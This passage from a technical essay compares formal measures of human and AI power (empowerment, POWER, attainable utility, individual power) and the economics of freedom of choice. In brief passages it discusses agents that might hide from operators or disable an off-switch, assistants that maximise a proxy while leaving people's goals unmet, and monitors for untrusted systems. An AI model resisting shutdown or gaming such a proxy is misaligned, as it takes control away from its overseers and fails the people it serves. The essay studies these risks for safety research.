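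They also object that empowerment may not reflect whether present choices restrict later ones. In one building, for example, a person chooses a red or a blue lamp in the morning. In the evening, after the lamp has gone out, they choose whether a gate will be permanently open or shut. In a second building, a wire connects the controls, so that a red lamp leads to an open gate and a blue lamp to a shut one. Each person can bring about either lamp color in the morning and either gate position in the evening, so empowerment is one bit in either building at either time. But only the first person can choose the lamp and the gate independently. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.667 in the first building and 0.617 in the second.

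This is a good argument for POWER over the usual version of empowerment. Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment, perhaps by measuring the channel from actions to whole sequences of states, which would give the first person two bits and the second one. The argument about the wire concerns how much choice the agent keeps, so it doesn't depend on a gate mattering more than a lamp. It would be just as strong if the evening choice were between two shades of grey.

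### Preserving attainable utility

Designers can also use attainable utility to restrain an AI system's behaviour. They can correct an incomplete reward function later, but by then the system may have done permanent damage. A robot might break expensive factory equipment or, in an example from Turner's thesis, kick a credit card under a fridge because no one thought to forbid it.

An earlier proposal was to limit such side effects by keeping the agent's empowerment low. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, reject this because empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Their own method gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them. Let Q(s, a) be the most value the agent could secure for an auxiliary goal after taking action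 a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum, over the auxiliary goals, of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = the sum, over the auxiliary goals, of Q(s, ∅)

new reward = task reward − λ × PENALTY / SCALE

The number λ (lambda) determines how cautious the agent is. It loosely expresses how far the designer suspects the task reward of being wrong.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off unless it acts. Hiding in the factory would let it achieve far more than it could while switched off. A penalty on any change discourages hiding, but a penalty on losses alone would not.

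They tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Each auxiliary goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and five such goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. A crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to achieve the goal its designers forgot to specify.

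The version that learned by trial and error failed a test with an off-switch. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so comparing one step of action with one step of inaction shows only a small difference. For the goal of staying switched on, the penalty is 1, but it should be 250 at the discount rate Turner and colleagues used. They suggest using a model of the environment to compare longer sequences of steps.

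The penalty is in units of value, but how much it reflects the stakes depends on the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are two goals, one for the lamp worth up to 1 and one for the town worth up to 100, and the agent could fully achieve both by leaving the controls alone. SCALE is then 101. The penalty is 1/101, or about 0.01, for wrecking the lamp and 100/101, or about 0.99, for jamming the gate open. Dividing by SCALE leaves the ratio of the two penalties at 100 to 1. If the designer first rescales each goal to run from 0 to 1, SCALE becomes 2, and the penalty for each accident is 1/2.

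Random goals between 0 and 1 make things worse. If a patient agent in the lamp room jams the panel on one colour, its average attainable utility falls from 0.999 to 0.5, about half the scale. Jamming the dam gate lowers the figure from 0.667 to 0.5, about a sixth of the scale. The penalty for jamming the panel is therefore about three times the penalty for jamming the gate, even if the gate jams open. Relative reachability, an earlier method that Turner and colleagues treat as a special case of their own, comes close to simply counting states. It has one auxiliary goal for each state, worth 1 if the agent gets there, and penalises only losses. By that standard, jamming the panel destroys 1,023 possibilities and jamming the gate destroys one.

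The normalisation makes sense because multiplying a reward function by a hundred does not change which behaviour is best, so the size of an agent's rewards does not show how much one goal matters compared with another. The figures of 1 and 100 for the lamp and the town are comparable only because the same people's values put them on one scale. A designer who has such a scale can supply auxiliary goals with their sizes intact, and the penalty will then reflect the stakes. But the method was made for designers who do not know the correct goal, and they have no such sizes to supply.

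*Towards a New Impact Measure* starts from the intuition that a bad impact is a decrease in *our* ability to achieve our goals, but it uses the agent's ability as a stand-in, partly because human attainable utility is much harder to model. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method therefore protects the agent's own options. If a robot's auxiliary goals concern only the inside of its factory, a flood in the town downstream doesn't affect its ability to achieve them, so the penalty is zero.

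## Can an assistant raise a person's empowerment and leave every goal out of reach?

An assistant can raise a person's empowerment and leave every goal out of reach in a small world that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed to show this. The assistant can connect the person either to a board of switches that serves none of the person's goals or to the doors of the rooms the person wants to enter. The board gives the person more bits of control, so an assistant that maximises the person's empowerment connects the board and leaves the doors shut.

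Stating this failure exactly requires a measure of whether people can attain their goals. The penalty method of Turner and colleagues protects the agent's own options, so it does not provide one. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, is based on the goals of the people around the agent.

### Individual power, step by step

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as the set of all states in which the person would have what they want. For example, the goal of a shut gate contains every state in which the gate is shut, whatever the weather or the colour of the lamp. The goals that the measure covers form the goal family. The assistant does not know which of these goals the person holds and does not try to find out, because Heitzig and Potham regard people's goals as changeable and hard to infer.

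For each goal g and state s, the capability C(s, g) is the discounted chance that the person would attain g if they pursued it:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already belongs to g

C(s, g) = 0 if events have come to an end outside g

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, in all other cases

As before, γ is the discount rate, so a goal that takes longer to attain has a lower capability. The average depends on a model of how the person would pursue g, including any mistakes, habits and beliefs about other people it assigns to them. The basic form of POWER instead assumes that the person acts optimally for every goal.

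Individual power adds up the capabilities and takes a logarithm:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g in the family, of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ = 2, a capability of one half contributes only a quarter to the sum, so unreliable control counts less than proportionally. The figures below omit discounting because it lowers every score in one-step examples by the same amount.

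Four versions of the dam gate show how the formula behaves when the family contains two goals, "gate open" and "gate shut".

| Gate | Empowerment, in bits | Individual power with ζ = 2, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Working switch | 1 | 1 |
| "Shut" always works, "open" works half the time | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Locked shut, no switch | 0 | 0 |
| No switch, a coin toss sets the gate | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, each goal has a capability of 0.5 whatever the person does, so the score is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1. Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly for the symmetry it produces. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs scores log₂ k, someone who faces a fixed outcome scores 0, and someone whose outcome is decided purely by chance among k equally likely ones scores −log₂ k. Empowerment is zero in both of the last two cases.

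The match in the second row is a coincidence. With ζ = 1, the individual power of that gate would be 0.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment if each outcome is its own goal.

### The axioms, and the one that treats all goals alike

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I(s) from seven axioms. Four of them lead to a sum over goals. Individual power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, and it rises whenever any capability rises. A goal equally attainable in two states does not affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal to the family changes nothing.

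A fifth axiom, on reliability, requires power to increase when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so high capabilities count more than proportionally. The sixth requires the ranking of states to stay the same when every capability shrinks by the same factor, as happens when everything takes one step longer. This leaves only powers C^ζ with ζ above 1. The last axiom requires the scores of two unrelated controls to add up when each pair of goals counts as a goal, which produces the logarithm. A room with both the lamp panel and the dam switch has 2,048 joint goals and scores 11 bits, 10 from the panel and 1 from the switch.

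The neutrality axiom requires that only the levels of capability matter, so swapping the capability for "town dry" with the capability for "lamp green" leaves a person's power unchanged. Neutrality suits an assistant that has no opinion about what people should want, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much each goal is worth. But it has a drawback when combined with the reliability axiom. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of keeping the town dry and a 90% chance of getting a green lamp. If an assistant lowers the first chance to 70% and raises the second to 100%, the sum of squares rises from 1.45 to 1.49, so the person has gained power by this measure.

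Heitzig and Potham point out that limiting each capability to the range from 0 to 1 prevents "utility monsters", people whose enormous stated utilities would otherwise dominate any total. But the limit also prevents a goal about a town from counting for more than a goal about a colour. Designers could weight each goal by its importance, but the published formula does not.

### The stakes enter through the goal family

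If individual power gives all goals equal weight, how the two rooms compare depends on which goals are in the family. In the comparison below, each room is a separate world, so a person at the panel can't attain goals about the gate, and a person at the dam can't attain goals about the lamp.

| Goal family | Lamp panel, in bits | Dam gate, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 1,024 colours, gate open, gate shut | 10 | 1 |
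| Lamp lit, gate open, gate shut | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp lit, gate shuts at 00:00, gate shuts at 00:01, and so on through the day | 0 | 10.5 |

With the family in the first row, individual power agrees with empowerment. The second family merges all the colours into one goal, on the assumption that people only care whether the lamp gives light, and the gate comes out ahead. Nobody has given the flood a higher value, but whoever wrote the list decided that the difference between two colours does not matter and the difference between an open gate and a shut one does. That is a judgement of stakes with only two grades, "counts" and "does not count". The third family divides the gate's 1,440 possible closing times into separate goals, which lifts the dam above the panel's original 10 bits although the dam is no more important than before.

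Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the family of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They suggest, as one option, making every possible state a goal, so that the model of the world determines the family and nobody can manipulate it separately. For the two rooms, this gives the comparison in the first row again. They also expect that designers could derive a family from what large language models have learned about common human goals. Such a family would probably include dry houses more often than particular shades of green, but designers would still need a rule for deciding when two wishes are the same.

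Goals that are already true can also raise the score. A prisoner in a cell where the lamp is lit, the town is dry and the door is locked scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if the goal family includes all three conditions, even though the prisoner controls none of them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the measure, avoids this by recommending families in which every course of events fulfils exactly one goal, so the prisoner scores zero. The 2026 version requires only that every state belong to at least one goal, which allows goals to overlap.

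### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Empowerment contains no goals, and individual power consists of nothing else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect them through a quantity they call goal revelation. Imagine an observer who knows the goal family but not which goal the person holds, and who begins by thinking all N goals equally likely. The observer then watches what happens. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal:

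Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the person's goal, and ξ (xi) is the whole sequence of states that follows. With N equally likely goals, revelation cannot exceed log₂ N. At the dam, an observer who sees the gate shut learns which of the two goals the person had, which is 1 bit.

Two things can keep revelation below its maximum. Different goals may call for the same behaviour, as when one person keeps the gate shut to protect a house and another to protect a vineyard. If a hundred goals lead to only two visible ways of acting, revelation is at most one bit. Noise may also make the results of different ways of acting indistinguishable to the observer.

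The main theorem puts the quantities in order:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that the person's actions actually transmit ≤ empowerment

B is a lower limit calculated from individual power. If no course of events satisfies two goals at once, an observer can guess a person's goal by looking at which one came true. The better people are at attaining their goals, the more often the guess is right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the success rate of the guesses into a minimum number of bits. If there are four such goals and a person attains each of them 90% of the time, B is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.

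The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. This broad definition of empowerment counts every state along the way and allows the person to react to events.

The chain implies that low empowerment limits how many goals a person can reliably attain. Someone with one bit, for example, cannot reliably attain whichever of four mutually exclusive goals they have. An assistant that drives a person's empowerment towards zero must therefore harm their ability to get what they want, unless they want only one thing. But high empowerment does not guarantee that ability. Empowerment can be large while revelation is zero, and revelation can be at its maximum while the person attains nothing.

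### The toggle board

Empowerment and goal attainment differ in the following case. A person stands in a hub with four doors, each leading to a different room. Their goal is to enter one particular room, so there are four possible goals. The wall has seven on-off switches. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait. The assistant chooses whether the doors or the switches work, and the other set does nothing.

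If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step, because they can flip any one of the seven switches or leave the board alone. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps and then stays there, or can remain in the hub throughout. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

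| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the whole history, in bits | 9 | 3.70 |
| Empowerment over the final state, in bits | 6 | 2.32 |
| Goal revelation, in bits | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of attaining the goal, for every goal | 0 | 1 |

Empowerment measured only over the final state gives the same ranking. After three steps the person can have changed up to three of the seven switches, which allows 64 final arrangements, compared with five final positions when the doors work.

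Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board always gives more empowerment than the doors if it has at least one more switch than there are goals. The margin grows without limit. With 1,000 switches and ten steps, the board gives almost 100 bits and the doors give 5.4. When the switches work, a person who pursues a goal pulls at a door that does not open, and the observer sees the same uneventful history whatever the goal.

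The switches correspond to the lamp panel in the earlier comparison of two rooms. An assistant that could connect a person to either the lamp panel or the dam, and that maximised their empowerment over one step, would connect the lamp panel and disconnect the dam.

A defender of empowerment could object that the choice of goal family determines the result in advance. If each of the 512 histories of the board were a goal, individual power on the board would also be 9 bits. The theorem therefore applies only where a designer can say that a person does not care about most of what they could control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think this is normal, since people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust is. That seems right for dust, but it is an empirical claim about people, and an assistant that has only the formula for empowerment cannot check it.

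One could also reply that the person could use the switches, perhaps to spell out a request for help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues answer that this could raise revelation to at most 2 bits, while the board would still score 9. Their small world also contains nobody who could read the message and open a door. If it included a helper, the switches would serve the person's goals, and individual power would rise.

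### The scrambled interface

Revelation can also be high without attainment. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a working interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that tells the observer nothing about the goal, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, the interface delivers the other goal when it doesn't fail. Revelation is still 0.9 bits for an observer who knows about the swap, but the person never gets what they want, and the lower limit B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

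The person in this example goes on acting as though the wires had not been swapped. Someone who noticed the swap could press the opposite button and recover everything, as with the dam switch wired backwards. Individual power drops only while the model of the person predicts they will press the wrong button, which is when they are in fact helpless. Individual power also gives a sensible score for the box that scrambles a person's actions. With k possible futures, the person has a 1/k chance of attaining each, so with ζ = 2 the score is −log₂ k.

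An assistant that maximised goal revelation could therefore settle on an interface that frustrates everybody in a consistent way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues nevertheless see a use for revelation in monitoring. They prove a second lower limit that needs only two figures from the records of a deployed system, the rate P at which users attain the goal they pursued and the average number K of goals that come true in one stretch of use, wanted or not. Revelation is at least

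P log₂ (P / q) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P) / (1 − q)), where q = K / N

If there are eight goals, users succeed 90% of the time and one goal comes true on average, the limit is 2.25 bits out of 3. If seven of the eight goals come true on average whatever the user wants, the same 90% success rate gives only 0.004 bits, because users would have done almost as well by luck. This corrects for POWER's confusion of luck with control. However, the formula also gives a positive number when users succeed less often than chance would predict, so a monitor has to check whether the success rate is above or below q. The records must also show what each user was trying to do, which ordinary logs often do not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on this figure, since that would corrupt it as a measurement.

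### How often the measures disagree by themselves

The toggle board and the swapped wires are extreme cases built to make a point. To compare the measures in ordinary conditions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person has eight actions, and each leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The person has one of the five outcomes as a goal and takes the action most likely to produce it.

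The order of the chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits per state, and revelation averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of that. Within an environment, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75 (1 means identical rankings), so they ordered roughly seven in eight pairs of states the same way. The same state ranked highest on both measures in 57.8% of environments. Revelation and the lower limit from individual power agreed less, with a rank correlation of 0.62 and the same highest-ranked state in 41.8% of environments.

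Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these agreement rates to a coin flip. That somewhat understates the agreement, since two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same top state only 2% of the time. When the measures had different top states, those states were usually ranked close together. On average, the state with the most revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the design of their simulation favours agreement. Every outcome is a possible goal for someone, so the environments contain nothing like the switches on the board, and no wires are crossed. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation shows that empowerment is a reasonable proxy for attainment when every outcome matters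 equally, but it does not test the case in which most outcomes are trivial.

The paper is a preprint dated November 2026, and Heitzig, one of its three authors, also helped to design individual power. The authors disclose extensive help from AI. One of them worked out the questions and candidate results in a long exchange with Anthropic's model Claude, which then drafted the text, carried out the derivations and wrote the code. That author steered the work and revised the prose, and the team used fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for errors. The authors take full responsibility for the contents. Readers have reason to want independent checks of the longer proofs and of the simulation, whose code is public. They can check the toggle-board result themselves with a few lines of counting.

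### Menus that are too long

An assistant can also fail people by giving them more options than they can handle, even if every option is worth having. Without noise, every new outcome raises empowerment, so an assistant that maximises it will keep adding options for as long as it can. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant guided by individual power would eventually stop adding them.

Their person makes mistakes. When there are k options and one of them is right, the person picks it with probability

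e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

The number β (beta) describes how careful the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfection. Each wrong option is as tempting as any other, so a longer menu brings more mistakes. If every option leads to a different goal, individual power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ (e^β / (e^β + k − 1))

As k grows, the first term rises and the second falls. Their sum is greatest at k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), rounded to a whole number. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 items. The person then picks the right one just over half the time, and the sum is 2.40 bits. With ζ = 3, which puts more emphasis on reliability, the best menu has about ten items.

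With every colour a goal, this can reverse the usual order of the two rooms. A person with β = 3 sets the gate correctly 95% of the time and scores 0.86 bits at the dam. At the panel they hit the colour they want only 2% of the time and score −1.40 bits. The gate stays ahead for anyone who would set it wrongly more than about one time in 47. However, it leads because people make fewer mistakes with it, which has nothing to do with the town. A sorted colour chart that reduced mistakes at the panel would put the panel back ahead.

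The result depends on whether the measure includes a model of the person's mistakes, not on whether it uses goals or states. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes such a model, and the original definition of empowerment does not. A researcher could add one to empowerment by treating the person's slips as noise in the channel from the outcome they intend to the outcome they get. For the same person, empowerment would then also peak, at 1.45 bits with nine options, and it would fall to 0.06 bits for the full panel.

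In the same model, an assistant has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a person wants the assistant to do A or B, and gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time. Each step multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.99. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's capability for either goal is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers conflict, the capability rises to 0.96. A further confirmation lowers it slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the reduction in mistakes. An assistant that maximised empowerment in the original sense would have no reason to ask.

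### Assistants that researchers have trained

Several groups have trained assistants to maximise people's empowerment or an approximation of it. They approximate because the capacity of a channel is hard to compute in any world of realistic size. According to Heitzig and Potham (2025), Du and colleagues (2020) used a stand-in based on how widely a person's final states vary when the person acts at random. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate how much a person's actions influence later states. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) say in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that such work typically used simple environments resembling grid worlds or video games.

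The second approach measures effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions people actually take and the states that follow. It omits empowerment's search for the best possible mixture of actions. Ji and colleagues point out that the two quantities have often been confused. On the toggle board they can lead to opposite choices, depending on whose behaviour the researchers simulate. A person who only ever tries the doors transmits 2 bits when the doors work and none when the switches do, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would open the doors. If the assistant estimated effective empowerment from a person who presses buttons at random, it would measure up to 9 bits on the board and choose the switches.

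Effective empowerment depends on people's habits. If a keeper always leaves a gate shut, an assistant could therefore disconnect the gate's switch without lowering the keeper's score. But the keeper would lose the ability to open the gate in an emergency that the simulated behaviour left out.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant that serves one user affects other people. They built grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal cell and then receive a new goal at a random open cell. The assistant learns to maximise the user's effective empowerment over each episode without knowing anyone's goals. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that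 moves at random.

The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a narrower range, 27% to 56%, for the same work, so the upper figure may depend on the version of the paper. The loss occurred even without a hostile assistant, because clearing the user's way in a small space often meant putting boxes in the bystander's way. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm.

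Heitzig and Potham's proposal addresses this problem by combining the individual power of everyone affected in a way that protects those with least. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and an assistant could raise the user to 10 bits by reducing the bystander to zero. The total would rise from 2 bits to 10. The proposed formula is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over people, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the weakest. With ξ = 1, the combined score would fall from 0 to slightly below 0, and no gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's last bit. The 2026 paper analyses such situations in theory and leaves tests of the approach to later work.

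### Language-model agents

Ellis and colleagues trained a language model to help people write code. They say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to train language-model agents on the principle of empowerment. Their method, Empower, relies on the idea that people have little influence over the result while typing predictable code, which carries little information because a reader could have guessed it. The assistant should write that part and stop when the person's next keystroke would affect the result.

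During training, a separate language model estimates how likely each continuation in a human-written program was, given the text before it. The researchers take the longest continuation whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold and train the assistant to produce exactly that much, so nobody has to rate the suggestions.

In a study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted, and the assistant made 38% fewer suggestions. In a larger test on hard coding problems, a language model played the programmer. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one that had received ordinary fine-tuning.

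These are good results for a coding assistant, but weaker evidence about empowerment as a measure of power. Ellis and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, their likelihood threshold approximates an upper bound on the empowerment of a stretch of text. But the benefit could equally come from the simpler habit of stopping before a guess becomes unreliable, which a designer could recommend without any theory of power.

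*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates the effective empowerment of the agents themselves from text records of what they did, and uses it as a proxy for general capability. Ellis and colleagues report that on web-browsing benchmarks the estimate correlated strongly with task success. The argument for the proxy assumes uniformly distributed rewards, so it too treats a lamp's colour as being as likely to matter as a flood. The work does not train an assistant to empower anyone.

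### Did any of the tests include many trivial options?

In the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues, the user mainly controls where to stand, and any open cell may be the next goal. As in the random environments of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, few of the user's bits are wasted, so empowerment should do about as well there as it ever will. The experiment could show bits moving from one person to another, but not an assistant giving a person bits they had no use for.

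Code is different because programs are full of choices that hardly matter, such as the names of variables or the order of two independent lines. Empower can't distinguish these from important ones. A choice among 16 equally likely variable names carries 4 bits, the same as a choice among 16 equally likely algorithms, and either may be enough to make the assistant stop and hand over to the programmer. Programmers in the study evidently tolerated this. But the assistant had learned only to reproduce text that people had written, so it couldn't add pointless options, and the simulated programmer's score depended on whether the program worked. An assistant that could redesign the editor and was rewarded for increasing the programmer's influence over the final text would face a situation much closer to the toggle board.

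A direct test would give a simulated user a few goals and several hundred controls that affect none of them, and would make the assistant choose which controls to keep working. Researchers could run it in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds by covering the walls with lamps that the user can switch on and off. They would need to train one assistant on a user who pursues goals and another on a user who acts at random because, according to the mathematics, only the second assistant would choose the lamps.

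## What has the study of freedom concluded about trivial options?

An assistant that keeps useless lamps working treats every distinguishable option as a gain for the user. Economists and philosophers who study freedom debated this assumption before it mattered for AI. Most of them do not equate a person's freedom with the number of options the person has, but they disagree about whether a trivial option adds no freedom or adds freedom of little value.

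Economists usually put the question in terms of opportunity sets. An opportunity set contains the options open to a person, who will end up with exactly one of them. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same.

### Three axioms and a proof

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for such a ranking, and each looks plausible.

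No choice: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. People with a single option have no choice, whatever the option is.

Extra option: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Having two options is better than having one.

Independence requires that if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing it from both, leaves their order unchanged.

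The only transitive ranking (one where A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C) that satisfies all three axioms is the cardinality rule, under which the larger set always offers more freedom. Foster (2010) gives a short two-step proof in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*.

Sets of equal size rank equally. For single options, this is the no-choice axiom. Suppose it holds for sets of k − 1 options, and let A and B have k options each. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves sets that rank equally, so by independence A and B do too. If they share nothing, let M be B with one option replaced by an option from A. M has k options and shares at least one with each of A and B, so it ranks equally with both, and A and B rank equally.

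Larger sets of options rank higher in freedom. If an option y is in a set C and an option x is not, the extra-option axiom gives {x, y} ≻ {y}. Adding the rest of C to both sides gives C ∪ {x} ≻ C, so every new option increases freedom. If A is larger than B, some part of A is the same size as B and ranks equal to it, and A's remaining options make A rank higher than B.

In the example of the two rooms, the no-choice axiom gives {flood} ~ {green}, and adding a red lamp to both sets gives {flood, red} ~ {green, red}. Likewise, {dry town} ~ {red}, and adding the flood to both gives {flood, dry town} ~ {flood, red}. The axioms therefore imply that the dam gate offers as much freedom as a lamp with two colours and less than one with three. Empowerment ranks positions in the same order when there is no noise.

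The no-choice axiom excludes importance, much as the neutrality axiom does for individual power. Foster demonstrates this by weakening the other two axioms. If adding an option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the axioms allow only the cardinality rule and a rule that ranks all sets equal. Foster then drops the part of independence about removing options, which is doubtful because adding one superb option to two unequal sets might make them equally good. The rules that remain count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. They never rank the dam gate above the lamp panel. The two tie with a cap of one or two, and the panel ranks higher with a larger cap.

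Pattanaik and Xu called their result, the cardinality rule, "the naive principle of simply counting" the available options. Cote (2021) reports in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that they considered it absurd and later rejected the conditions that led to it. They objected that, by this rule, a traveller who can take a red car or a blue car is as free as one who can take a car or a train.

Foster offers a limited defence of counting options. If we know only that the options differ, we can do little but count them. But we usually know something about what people prefer, so anyone who ranks all single options equally has to explain why that knowledge should not matter.

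### Bad options and traffic lights

The economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we should judge people's wellbeing partly by their real opportunities to live in ways they value, objected to measuring freedom by counting options. In Foster's version of his comparison, one set contains a great option, a terrific one and a wonderful one, and another contains a bad option, an awful one and a dismal one. The cardinality rule ranks the sets as equally free, and would rank the second as freer if it gained a miserable fourth option.

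The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a related objection in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes as a matter of how many doors are open. If we only counted restrictions, a country that outlawed worship but had few traffic lights could turn out freer than a tolerant country with many. Taylor argued that we care far more about a ban on worship than about a traffic light because of the purposes that each freedom serves. On his view, as Cote summarises it, one person is freer than another if they can pursue more purposes, or more important ones.

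By that standard, the dam gate offers more freedom than the lamp panel to anyone who cares about the town, but it may offer very little to someone who does not. Taylor and Sen ask what options are worth to the person who has them, whereas the stakes of 100 at the dam reflect the interests of the people downstream.

### Ranking a set by its best option

The standard fix in economics is the indirect utility rule, which ranks each set by its best option. Foster shows that the rule follows from a few axioms if the no-choice axiom is replaced by one that ranks single-option sets by the person's preferences. On the scale used for the two rooms, the panel is worth 1 and the gate 100, so the rule ranks the gate higher.

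A drawback of the rule is that it ignores the options a person would turn down. Foster describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. The rule gives her the same score whether she can choose from many careers or society allows her only that one. Sen compared a person starving for lack of food with one who is starving because of a religious fast and could eat. They end up with the same outcome, but Sen thought the one who could eat was better off.

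The room with no switch and the dam gate locked shut scores 100, the same as the room with the working gate, because the best outcome in both is a dry town. A monitor that used this rule would register no change when an untrusted system acquired the switch, because flooding the town is never the best option.

Foster mentions in passing that if a mortal enemy made the choice, a set would be worth only as much as its worst option, and adding options could only lower its value. Stakes, as this comparison has used the term, are the difference between a set's value when a friend chooses from it and its value when an enemy does.

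### Counting only options worth having

Another repair still counts options but leaves out those that nobody would sensibly want. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) traces it to Jones and Sugden (1982). In their view, a new option improves a person's freedom of choice only if someone could rationally prefer it to everything already available. Economists call such options eligible. Sen's example of an ineligible option is a second car much like the one on offer but with a defective gearbox.

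This repair handles Sen's car well and the dam badly. Reasonable people could favour almost any lamp colour, and *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) lists the colour of one's curtains among the choices through which people express themselves. But no reasonable person would flood the town. If we count eligible options within each room, the panel has 1,024 and the gate has one, so the panel's lead doubles. Leaving out the flood makes sense when measuring how well a person's options serve them, but much less sense when measuring what an untrusted system could do, because the options that no reasonable person would take include the most dangerous ones.

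Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. To compare sets A and B, they combine the two, find the options that are essential in the combined set, and count how many of those belong to A and how many to B. If every option is always essential, this method becomes the cardinality rule. If each set has exactly one essential option, it becomes the indirect utility rule.

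In one version, an option is essential if at least one preference a reasonable person might hold ranks it best. If every reasonable person prefers a dry town to any lamp colour, the shut gate is the only essential option in the pool of 1,026 outcomes. The gate then scores one and the panel zero, which reverses the ranking from counting within each room. But the locked room would also score one, so the gate again ranks above the panel because of its best outcome, not because of the control it gives.

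The method can also rank sets in a circle, as Puppe and Xu prove with six abstract options. Sen's cars can illustrate their pattern. Suppose three defective cars are each worth having unless a sound car is available, while a bicycle and a train ticket are always worth having. The defective cars then rank above the bicycle and ticket, three to two, and the bicycle and ticket rank above the sound car, two to one. But the sound car ranks above the defective cars, one to zero.

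Any repair that uses preferences also has to say whose preferences count. Costella gives the example of Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. A ranking based on his new preferences implies that he has lost nothing. To avoid this, economists have used the preferences a reasonable person might hold, but they disagree about what is reasonable. Deriving reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values requires knowledge that observers, and sometimes the person, lack. Costella argues that a person's actual preferences are enough if the ranking measures how far the options let people express themselves.

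### Mixing number and quality

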